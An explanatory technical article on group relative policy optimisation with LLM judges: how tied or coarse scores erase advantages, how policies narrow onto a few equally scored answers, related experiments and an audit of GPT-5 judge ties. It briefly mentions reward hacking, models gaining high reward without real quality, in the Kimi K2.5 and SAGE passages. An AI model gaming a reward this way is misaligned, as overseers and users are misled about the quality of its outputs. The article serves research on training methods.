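# Group relative policy optimisation with an LLM judge: how coarse scores can stall exploration

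## How group relative policy optimisation learns from a judge's scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. The training program samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and adjusts the model to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If a problem has a known solution, a few lines of code can score the answers. Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so developers often use another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to score them. Judges tend to give many answers the same score, or nearly the same. Because GRPO learns only from differences between scores, this tendency directly affects what the model learns, and it may also affect how varied the model's answers remain.

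A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Together, these steps define a probability distribution over whole answers, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy learns without example answers to copy. It produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model's parameters in the direction that should raise the average reward. If every answer to an easy prompt receives at least 7 out of 10, an algorithm that reinforced answers in proportion to their reward would push all of them up, including the worst. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt. The difference is the advantage, which is positive for an answer better than usual and negative for a worse one.

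In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard method, the baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in the paper *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, largely to remove that network. A value model is typically about as big as the policy and needs a similar amount of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline, which takes much less memory and computation.

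### From scores to an update

The program begins by sampling G answers to a prompt from the current policy. These answers are the group. DeepSeek used 64 per question in the original experiments; many experiments with judges use eight. Each answer i then receives a reward r_i, and the program computes its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)

Here the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* has no ε, so implementations add it to avoid dividing zero by zero when all the rewards are equal. Every token of answer i gets the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probabilities of a good opening and a bad ending together.

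Next comes the update itself. For each token the program takes the ratio ρ of two probabilities, the one that the policy gives the token now and the one that it gave when it wrote the answer. It then adjusts the parameters to increase

min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A_i )

averaged over the tokens of each answer and then over the group. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c at 0.2, say, a token in an above-average answer stops gaining from this term once its probability stands 20% above where it began, and a token in a below-average answer stops losing once it stands 20% below. The purpose is to prevent one batch of answers from moving the policy too far. Clipping only matters when the program takes several steps on the same batch. DeepSeek's original run took a single step per batch, where ρ equals 1 and the limits play no part.

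The last part of GRPO is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. The penalty subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. PPO usually includes the penalty in each token's reward, whereas GRPO makes it a separate term in the training objective, so it doesn't affect the advantages. The penalty therefore still acts when every advantage in a group is zero, and in that case it can only pull the policy back towards the reference model. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in 2024. By *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company was varying the penalty's strength by domain and had found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results for mathematics.

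The rewards in that first paper came from a trained reward model, a network that outputs a number directly. Such a network seldom gives two different answers exactly the same number. DeepSeek presented graded rewards as an advantage of GRPO over a simpler method that keeps the correct answers and trains on them. GRPO can reinforce higher-scoring answers more strongly than others, but only when the scores differ.

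### What a judge returns

A judge reads the prompt and an answer and writes text, which a program turns into a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most common formats for a single question put to a judge. In one, the judge gives a true-or-false verdict on whether the answer meets a criterion. In the other, it rates from 0 to 10 how well the answer meets the criterion. The judge may also write a critique before or after the verdict.

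A prompt usually has more than one criterion. Its rubric lists the criteria and their weights, and the reward is a weighted total. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use with true-or-false verdicts, the program adds the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of all the positive weights. Faults such as a dangerous recommendation can have negative weights, which lower the total but aren't counted in the divisor.

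Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish infant gives 5 points for naming the warning signs, 3 for a correct dose and 2 for plain language. Three yes-or-no criteria allow eight patterns of success and failure, but these weights produce only seven different rewards. An answer that only names the warning signs gets 0.5, and so does an answer that omits them but meets the other two criteria, though a paediatrician would not consider the two equal. With equal weights, the three criteria give only four possible rewards. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that binary checklists are easy to add up but coarse, whereas free-text critiques express more but are hard to turn into a number. They see descriptions of several levels of quality as a compromise. Of the nineteen methods in their main table, eight train with GRPO and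 a ninth with an extension of it, so rubric totals are often used with GRPO.

So far the judge has scored each answer alone, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers at a time and picks the better one. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and each answer's reward can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge must always pick a winner and its choices are consistent, the answers will be strictly ranked and get eight different rewards. This happens even when the answers are equally good, in which case the ranking is meaningless.

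A coarse score is a reward that takes few distinct values in practice, whatever the judge's scale. A 0-to-10 rating is coarse if the judge nearly always gives 7 or 8.

Large developers train models with LLM judges. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model itself as a judge, with several votes per judgment, to give feedback on open-ended questions. Taking six votes instead of one raised the model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a judge prefers the right answer, from 87.0% to 89.6%. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, published in July 2025 by Moonshot, another Chinese company, describes how the model ranks its own answers to creative writing and open-ended questions by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, in December 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO with rule-based rewards for reasoning and a "generative reward model" (the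 usual laboratory term for a judge) for general tasks. The judge used a separate rubric for each prompt.

The reports from 2026 go further in the same direction. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends judges from chat to coding and search agents, and specifies that they serve as "fine-grained evaluators" rather than "binary adjudicators". It uses several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its answering. GRPO produces a set of specialist models, and a single final model then learns to imitate more than ten of them. This imitation step replaces the mixed round of reinforcement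 learning used in the previous version. The final model presumably inherits some of whatever breadth or narrowness the specialists acquired under their judges, though that would also depend on the imitation step.

Moonshot's insistence on fine grading suggests that its engineers see coarse scores as a handicap. But a judge asked for fine distinctions may not make them, and even judges built on models as strong as GPT-5 still give many answers identical scores.

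### Eight answers, one point apart

If a judge rates a group of eight answers 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each 7 is 0.125 below the mean, so its advantage is about −0.38, while the 8 is 0.875 above the mean and has an advantage of about +2.65.

Now suppose the last answer is far better and the judge gives it a 10. The mean rises to 7.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.99. The distances from the mean and the standard deviation have both tripled, so the advantages are again −0.38 seven times and +2.65 once. In general, if one answer in eight scores d points above seven equal ones, it lies 7d/8 above the mean and the standard deviation is d√7/8. Its advantage is therefore √7, or about 2.65, for any d that is large compared with ε. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives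 −0.35 and +2.47, but d still cancels.) GRPO therefore gives a slight improvement the same advantage as a large one when the other seven answers are tied. Even a gap of a hundredth of a point yields +2.65, which is harmless if the gap reflects quality but amplifies noise if it does not.

When a group contains three or more different scores, GRPO's advantages depend on the relative spacing of the scores as well as their rank, because dividing by the standard deviation preserves that spacing. The last row of this table shows an example.

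| Scores in the group | Advantages in GRPO | Advantages with the mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| seven 7s, one 8 | −0.38 (seven times), +2.65 | −0.125 (seven times), +0.875 |
| seven 7s, one 10 | −0.38 (seven times), +2.65 | −0.375 (seven times), +2.625 |
| eight 7s | 0 (eight times) | 0 (eight times) |
| one 6, five 7s, one 8, one 10 | −1.24, −0.34 (five times), +0.56, +2.36 | −1.375, −0.375 (five times), +0.625, +2.625 |

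Some of the largest training runs use the calculation in the right-hand column. *DeepSeek-V3.2* defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, with no division, although DeepSeek still calls the method GRPO. Moonshot's algorithm for Kimi K2, a relative of GRPO, also subtracts the mean without dividing. In those systems, a lone 10 gets three times the advantage of a lone 8. As in the original GRPO, though, if every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero.

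That row can conceal real differences. Suppose the eight answers have true qualities of 6.80, 6.91, 6.98, 7.05, 7.12, 7.20, 7.33 and 7.45. A judge able to report these numbers would produce advantages from about −1.50 for the worst answer to +1.70 for the best, which is a usable signal. A judge that rounds to whole numbers gives eight sevens, so every deviation from the mean is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. If the best answer then improves slightly, from 7.45 to 7.55, it crosses the rounding threshold. Its score jumps to 8 and its advantage from 0 to +2.65. The other seven answers all get −0.38, so the second best, at 7.33, is treated the same as the worst.

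Two answers in a group tie when they have exactly the same reward. A tied group, which some papers call a "zero-variance group", is one in which all the rewards are the same. Ties and tied groups need separate counts because a group can contain many ties and still produce an update. The group with seven 7s and one 8 has 21 ties among its 28 pairs, or 75%, but it is not a tied group. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, where 15 of the 28 pairs tie, about 54%. They use the share of tied pairs and the share of tied groups together to measure reward resolution, which is how well the rewards separate the answers within a group. A high share of tied groups means that much of the training produces no learning signal. A high share of tied pairs in groups that are not fully tied means that there is a signal, but it gives little information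 about most of the answers.

### Exploration, and what it means for training to stall

GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy samples. Exploration means sampling answers unlike the policy's usual ones, and without it better answers are never scored. If the policy produces a better kind of answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will include one about 0.8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. Even when a group includes one, GRPO does not reinforce it if the judge gives every answer the same score, such as 7.

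One way to encourage exploration is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the policy's probabilities so that unlikely tokens appear more often. Moonshot did this early in training Kimi K2, for creative writing and complex reasoning, and lowered the temperature later. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives the risk of "premature convergence to suboptimal solutions" as one reason for starting with a high temperature.

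Entropy is one of two common measures of how much variety a policy retains. It measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, and is the sum of −p log p over the possible outputs, where p is the probability of each. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39 (in natural logarithms). If one of the four takes 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17. A policy with low entropy gives nearly the same output each time. Nobody can list all possible answers, so researchers tend to average the entropy over single tokens. This average can stay fairly high even if the policy is only rewording one idea.

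The other measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. It detects variety only indirectly. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With eight attempts, the first policy's expected pass@8 rises to 99.6%, while the second's stays at 50%. A policy that gains at pass@1 and loses at pass@k has probably become more reliable on problems it could already solve and lost some of its rarer successes. However, pass@k needs a clear standard of success, which judge-scored tasks often lack.

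The claim that coarse scores "stall" exploration can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

When all the answers in a group get the same score, there may be no update. The policy then learns nothing from the computation used to generate and judge them. Moonshot guards against the equivalent problem in mathematics, where prompts that are too easy or too hard give little signal because the answers all pass or all fail. It selects prompts of moderate difficulty, measured by the model's pass@k before reinforcement learning. A coarse judge can bring the problem back even on a prompt of ideal difficulty, by rounding answers of different quality to the same score. Without an update, however, the policy also keeps its variety, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and of training on other prompts.

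Learning can also stall while updates continue, if noise drives them. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge, which may read the same text a little differently each time, gives seven of them a 7 and one an 8. The answer with the 8 gets an advantage of +2.65. The parameters move, so training appears to be under way to anyone tracking the size of the updates, but the direction of the movement has nothing to do with quality. Such steps have no consistent direction unless the judge's errors favour a particular sort of answer, such as longer ones, in which case the policy drifts that way. *R3*, a 2025 study of generative reward models, offers some evidence that this matters. It found that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer and needs no advantages, generally gave stronger and more stable results than GRPO with reward models of comparable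 size. *R3*'s explanation is that poorly calibrated scores probably made GRPO's advantages noisy or biased. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it because the two methods differ in other ways too.

In the remaining sense, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of failed exploration, updates push the policy towards an ever narrower set of answers. The average reward may climb steadily as the policy concentrates on a few kinds of answer that the judge scores well. Only a measure of variety would show that other kinds, some perhaps just as good or better, are disappearing from the samples.

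These conditions can cause one another. A policy that has narrowed will fill a group with eight near-copies of one answer, and even an excellent judge should give them the same score. When the scores tie, the update vanishes and the policy stays narrow. A rising share of tied groups late in training could therefore as easily result from lost variety as cause it. To tell which, an experimenter has to measure the variety of the answers separately from the scores.

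## Three answers, two equal scores: why a policy narrows

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in only three ways. It gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.4. A and B each receive a reward of 1, and C receives 0. Although A and B score the same, training will still widen A's lead over B.

The simplest policy of this kind stores one adjustable number, a logit z, for each answer. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

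p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The average reward is the sum of p_j r_j, which is 0.6 at the start. If z_i rises slightly, p_i grows at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and every other p_j shrinks at the rate p_i p_j. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives the push that gradient ascent applies to each logit:

push on z_i = p_i (r_i − mean reward)

This is 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.20 for A, 0.1 × 0.4 = +0.04 for B, and 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24 for C. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, about 0.49 here, which roughly doubles all three pushes without changing their proportions.

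A and B have the same advantage, so their updates differ only because of the factor p. The policy samples A five times as often as B, so A receives five times as much reinforcement. A group of eight contains, on average, four As and 0.8 Bs. About 43% of groups contain no B, and in those groups B's logit does not change.

The ratio of A's probability to B's equals exp(z_A − z_B), so it grows as long as updates raise z_A more than z_B. This table shows the exact calculation, with very small steps, as C's probability falls toward zero.

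| C | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 13.9% | 77.5% | 8.6% | 9 |
| 3.9% | 90.8% | 5.3% | 17 |
| 1.0% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 33 |

B's probability first rises to about 10.1% and then falls, even though B has the highest score available. If A and B had split C's probability in proportion to their own probabilities, B would have ended near 17%.

Once C is gone, the mean reward is 1 and every push is zero, so nothing gives B back the share it lost. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a flat objective: a policy that always gives one correct answer has the same average reward as a policy that spreads itself over all of them. (Strictly, under the exact gradient C never quite reaches zero and A's lead goes on growing, ever more slowly. In a real run C simply stops turning up in the samples.)

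Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove the general version in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. For any two outcomes i and j with advantages a_i and a_j, the logarithm of p_i/p_j changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j. Their conclusion that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, whatever the optimisation algorithm, is too strong, because the factors p_i and p_j come from following the ordinary gradient of the logits. An update that multiplied each probability by exp(step size × advantage) and then rescaled them to add up to 1 would also raise the average reward, but it would keep A and B at five to one throughout.

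Now suppose that B's true quality, as an expert would score it, is 1 and A's is 0.8, but the judge's scores are too coarse to separate them. The narrowing then limits quality as well as variety. Once the policy gives C only 1% of the time, its average true quality is about 0.80, whereas a policy that always gave B would reach 1.

A finer judge would take time to correct this. If A, B and C receive rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the pushes are +0.15, +0.05 and −0.20, so A's lead still grows at first. Once C's share falls below a quarter of B's, A scores below the mean, so its advantage turns negative and training moves the policy towards B. A's advantage never turns negative when the judge gives A and B the same score.

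The toy case simplifies real training. Its three logits move independently, whereas a language model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing A may also make B more likely if the two are worded similarly. The calculation also uses the exact gradient, whereas a real run estimates it from a handful of samples, so on some prompts B will get ahead by chance.

### What the KL penalty preserves

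The KL penalty holds the policy close to a reference model, so one might expect it to protect B. At the theoretical optimum it does. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_ref · exp(r / β)

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this means for variety. Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B gives

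p(A) / p(B) = [p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so the ratio doesn't depend on β. If the reference model is the toy case's starting policy and β is 0.04, the value in DeepSeek's first GRPO run, the optimum is 83% A, 17% B and practically no C. With β at 1, it is 67% A, 13% B and 20% C. The ratio of A to B is five to one in both. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effective β from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't change this ratio. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction doesn't change it either. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that some implementations of GRPO may do this by accident.

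The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's relative probabilities for answers with equal scores. If A and B score the same and the reference model gives B a thousandth as often as A, the optimal policy does too, however good B is.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same formula. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal policy, so the policy cannot collapse completely. But that probability may be very small. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, for two answers the reference model finds equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring one about 10^43 times as probable when β is 0.001, and about 12 times as probable when β is 0.04.

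At the optimum, coarse scores can preserve more variety than fine but noisy ones. A tie leaves the reference ratio between A and B unchanged, whereas a judge that gave A 0.8 and B 0.7 for no good reason would nearly eliminate B under a weak penalty. Coarse scores do harm when they hide a real difference in quality. If the reference policy favours A by five to one and β is 0.04, B needs a reward only 0.064 higher than A's to become equally likely, and a judge that scores in steps of 0.1 could easily miss a gap of that size.

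However, training may not reach the optimum. Dymetman shows one reason with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 are correct. Each token depends only on the one before it, so the model has no access to the first token when it writes the last. It can still get a perfect score by always writing the same correct sequence.

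Dymetman trained the model with penalties of different strengths. At β = 0.2, 97% of the probability was on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%. Six correct sequences that together hold about 49% of the ideal distribution had almost no probability left. Training with a different objective produced a policy in the same small family that was much closer to the ideal, so the model's limits don't fully explain the result. The policy also collapsed under a weak penalty when Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the ideal exactly. The early pressure to be correct was enough to cause the collapse, much as in the three-answer case.

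Weakening the penalty therefore looks like a poor way to preserve variety, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argued in 2022 that training without a penalty leads to collapse. Yet *SAGE* (2026) lists several earlier methods that drop or loosen the penalty to increase variety. Some improved pass@k, but often with unstable training, reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. A weak penalty lets the policy move away from the reference model, and where it goes depends on the rest of the training method.

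### Experiments with checkable and artificial rewards

None of the experiments below uses an LLM judge. In one, a chat experiment, a trained reward model gives the scores. In the others, either a program checks the answers or the researchers invented the rewards for an artificial task. Those experiments show how GRPO and similar methods treat answers with equal scores, but not how often a judge produces such scores.

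In the closest test of the toy case on a real language model, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training, whereas the optimum formula predicts that it would keep its original proportions of 1s and 2s. Some runs settled on 2, which suggests that chance gave one answer an early lead and training then enlarged it.

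Sinha and colleagues tested a starting imbalance directly. In a grid world with two end points of equal reward, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other, the same five-to-one ratio as in the toy example. GRPO reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the one with more paths, despite an added entropy bonus.

They also trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. After GRPO, the models' samples covered 16% of the valid answers in causal inference, 32% in 3D reconstruction and 9.5% in a task about Boolean programs. When the researchers added a form of diversity bonus, dividing each reward by how often that answer appeared in its group, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. This supports the idea that frequency drives the narrowing. But the comparison doesn't include the model before training,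 so it doesn't show how much coverage GRPO had removed.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports a larger study, on theorem proving. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. Lean's checker gives a valid proof 1 and anything else 0, so all valid proofs of a theorem tie. For the first 800 theorems, the researchers ranked the sampled proofs by their probability under the original model and measured how often training made the valid proofs at each rank more probable. Training did this more often for proofs that were already likely and almost never for the rarest, a pattern the researchers call rank bias.

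On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred. A proof that the model finds once in 500 tries hardly affects its success rate on a single attempt, but greatly affects whether any of 512 attempts succeeds. The number of different proofs per training step also fell steadily, which is direct evidence of lost variety.

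He and colleagues skipped every group in which all the attempts succeeded or all failed. The model therefore narrowed while learning only from groups with different scores, so missing updates cannot explain the narrowing.

The researchers argue that GRPO's objective does not inherently favour likely proofs. Raising an unlikely proof's probability by 20% improves the objective as much as raising a likely one's by 20%, and takes less probability from other answers. They suspect that the preference for likely proofs comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into parameter changes. The toy case suggests, more specifically, that close variants of a likely proof may appear several times in a group and reinforce one another through their shared text, while a rare proof gets little reinforcement from the others.

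When the program took two or three update steps on each batch instead of one, the model did better with many attempts. He and colleagues attribute this to the first step pushing likely proofs to the clipping limit, which leaves later steps to work on the unlikely ones. These runs also had a stronger KL penalty, with β at 0.10 instead of 0.02. But a control run with only the stronger penalty prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts without improving much on the original model, and it did not make rare proofs more likely. The penalty preserved variety without promoting neglected answers, as one would expect from the formula for the optimum.

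Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, built a task whose scores resemble those of a judge who gives many answers a 7 and one a 10. GPT-2-small, a very small, early language model, moves down a tree by choosing left or right four times, so there are 16 possible paths. One target path earns 1.0. Paths that start like the target but end elsewhere earn a negative reward, and all the others earn 0.7. If the penalty applies to the other paths that share the target's first two steps, 12 of the 16 paths earn 0.7. If it applies to all the other paths that share the first step, eight do.

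The researchers tested three penalty sizes with each arrangement, making six settings, and ran each setting five times with groups of 16. A random walk would take the target path about 6% of the time. Over the last 50 of 250 training steps, GRPO took it between 0% and 40% of the time, and less than 5% in three of the six settings. In one of those three, the runs had sampled the target path, which was the best answer, early in training, but the updates did not preserve it.

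The main cause was that the target shares its opening with bad paths. All the tokens of an answer share one advantage, so the target's first steps also receive the negative advantages of those paths. With two shared steps and a penalty of −1, the four paths that begin like the target have an average reward of −0.5, compared with 0.4 for all sixteen. If the policy samples all sixteen equally, training makes the target's opening less likely, even though the target has the highest reward. When Sullivan and Koller reduced the weight of tokens that several answers share, the target's frequency rose to between 36% and 75%.

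The rewards were the same in both versions, so the ties at 0.7 did not start the problem, but they could make it permanent. Once all sixteen answers in a group earn 0.7, every advantage is zero, and the reward of 1.0 has no effect until the policy happens to sample the target again.

*G2RPO* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) gives a more general account of how correct answers compete. They sort a model's answers into modes, or distinct ways of solving a problem, and treat the modes' shares of probability as a point in a simplex. For three modes the simplex is a triangle, and each corner stands for a policy that uses only one of them. They show that GRPO keeps pushing the point towards a corner, so that one correct strategy ends up dominating the others. The analysis concerns tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. It makes the three-answer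 result look less like an accident of the example, but it depends on sorting answers into separate modes, which may be difficult for essays or advice.

In an experiment closer to judge-scored training, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, using a trained reward model that produces finely graded scores. After GRPO, a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally different answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. The policy became somewhat narrower in meaning, but it did not collapse like the policy in the task with 1s and 2s. The tasks and models differ too much to say whether the finer scores prevented a collapse.

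### Whether binary rewards cause entropy collapse

Researchers often report that entropy falls steeply during GRPO training, and some attribute this to the reward having only two values. Song, Lu and Liang, of Tencent AI Lab, make this claim in what they call a progress report. Using checkpoints of Qwen3-4B from training on mathematics problems, they calculated the gradient that each of 32 answers to a question would contribute, and found that the gradients fell into two clusters. They infer that training with binary rewards resembles learning from pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and that the coarse reward is the main cause of entropy collapse.

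The evidence for the second inference is weak. Each answer's gradient is multiplied by its advantage, and with binary rewards a group has just two advantages, one positive and one negative. The gradients would therefore probably form two clusters whether or not entropy is collapsing. To test the claim, the researchers would have to train the same model with finer rewards and see whether its entropy stayed high for longer, but they report no such comparison. They also removed the KL penalty, which may affect entropy too.

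The evidence for the loss of variety is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three existing models from one line of development on 60 competition problems, with 640 attempts at each problem. The first was a base model, the second had learned from worked examples, and the third had also been through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Both kinds of training reduced the diversity of answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more and brought no gain in pass@k. Greater accuracy partly explains the fall in diversity, because a model that solves more problems gives fewer different final answers, but it does not so easily explain the lack of gain in pass@k.

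Other researchers trace the same symptom to other causes. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to GRPO's lack of a mechanism for regulating entropy. Sinha and colleagues blame maximising average reward, and He and colleagues blame the optimiser. These explanations overlap, and several could apply to the toy case. Its rewards are binary, but A's lead grows because of the multiplier p, and it would still grow at first with rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0. When the top scores are tied, though, nothing later corrects that lead.

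A fall in entropy is also an incomplete measure of the damage. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that it does not directly show whether repeated sampling can still produce a correct answer. Entropy falls if a policy drops only wrong answers, which does little harm. It also falls if the policy drops B as well, which may matter, and entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

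### A possible feedback loop

These results suggest how narrowing could sustain itself under a coarse judge. Training concentrates the policy on a few kinds of answer. Similar answers get similar scores, and a coarse judge makes many of those scores equal. The groups then carry less information about which answers are better, so training is less able to correct an early mistake about which kind to favour. The experiments above support only parts of this hypothesis.

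The early part has fairly good support, at least with checkable rewards. Sullivan and Koller also measured how much the answers within a group overlapped while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Answers shared longer openings as accuracy levelled off, and with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. Shared openings are a crude measure of similarity, but their growth fits the hypothesis.

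A rise in ties is harder to interpret, because it can happen without any narrowing between A and B. In the toy case, a group of eight ties if it contains only As and Bs. The chance of this grows from under 2% at the start to 92% when C is down to 1%, and it would grow just as much if A and B kept their ratio of five to one, because these ties come from the policy learning to avoid C. How often real groups tie under a judge, and whether they tie because the answers are uniformly good or uniformly bad, has to be measured separately.

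Narrowing causes a separate problem when B is better than A and someone replaces the judge with one that can tell them apart. The policy can then learn about B from the new judge's scores only in groups that contain a B. About 76% of groups would include one if A and B had kept their ratio of five to one, but only 21% do at 33 to one. The better judge would still help, but more slowly, and if B had fallen to one answer in ten thousand, it would hardly help at all.

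The KL penalty works against the loop, since it still acts when a group's scores tie and the reference model usually has more variety. A strong enough penalty might restore B faster than other groups reduce it. A direct test would start two runs from the same policy, with the same judge, and round the scores in only one. If the hypothesis is right, the run with rounded scores should lose kinds of answer that the other keeps, and recover them more slowly after the rounding stops.

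## How many answers GPT-5 scores the same

Whether coarse scores can sustain such a loop depends on how often a capable judge gives equal scores to unequal answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this for GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question chatbots and vote on the answers. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from that model with different standing instructions, and one from a larger Llama. GPT-5 scored each answer separately, at temperature 0, giving a whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation.

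GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available values, and it gave identical scores to the two answers in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs. Only 16.1% of the pairs had identical reference labels, which are quality scores between 0 and 1 supplied with the data. Landesberg takes these labels as given and acknowledges that they are a proxy for true quality.

GPT-5's scores for any one prompt must cluster on the same few values, because having only 20 values does not explain so many ties. If GPT-5 had used all 20 equally often and at random, two answers would have tied 5% of the time.

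Since 66.5% of pairs tied on average, GPT-5 must have given all four answers the same score on about a third of the prompts or more. Four answers make six pairs, and at most three of those pairs can tie unless all four answers do. The answers in a group of eight would all tie less often, but a GRPO group comes from a single policy, so its answers are probably more alike than these were. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg had one Llama model write all four answers and GPT-4.1-mini judge them. The judge tied 69.4% of the pairs, compared with 57.8% when it scored answers from the mixed set of models, though 24 prompts are too few for a firm estimate.

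### What GRPO keeps of a judge's scores

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels across a whole dataset. GPT-5 looks moderately good on that test, with a correlation of 0.47, but the correlation is only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

The two figures differ because some prompts get better answers than others, whichever model writes them. Suppose the reward of answer i is

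r_i = m + e_i

where m is the part that all the answers to the prompt share and e_i is what sets answer i apart. The group mean is m plus the mean of the e's, so when GRPO subtracts it, m disappears:

r_i − mean(r) = e_i − mean(e)

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. GRPO discards these differences. A judge that gave 90 to every answer to an easy question and 60 to every answer to a hard one could agree well with the labels overall, yet every advantage would be zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of success. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, only the success test can rank them.

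If two answers to the same prompt differed by 10 points in the labels (on a 100-point scale), their GPT-5 scores differed by only 1.8 points on average. Among pairs where both the scores and the labels differed, GPT-5 gave the higher score to the answer with the higher label 67.6% of the time, so it also made many errors on pairs it did not score the same.

Landesberg measures the practical effect by choosing the highest-scoring of the four answers, picking at random if several tie for first. Recovery is the gain over a random choice, as a share of the gain that a perfect choice would bring. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. On 99% of the prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score and the choice between them was random.

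The audit only selects among fixed answers. Landesberg trained no model and presents the link to reinforcement learning as an analogy. A tie between the two worst answers doesn't affect which answer is selected, but GRPO loses information because it uses every score in the group. GRPO also trains on many groups, so a weak signal can add up across thousands of updates if its errors are random. A recovery of 21% therefore doesn't mean that GRPO would achieve a fifth of the possible improvement.

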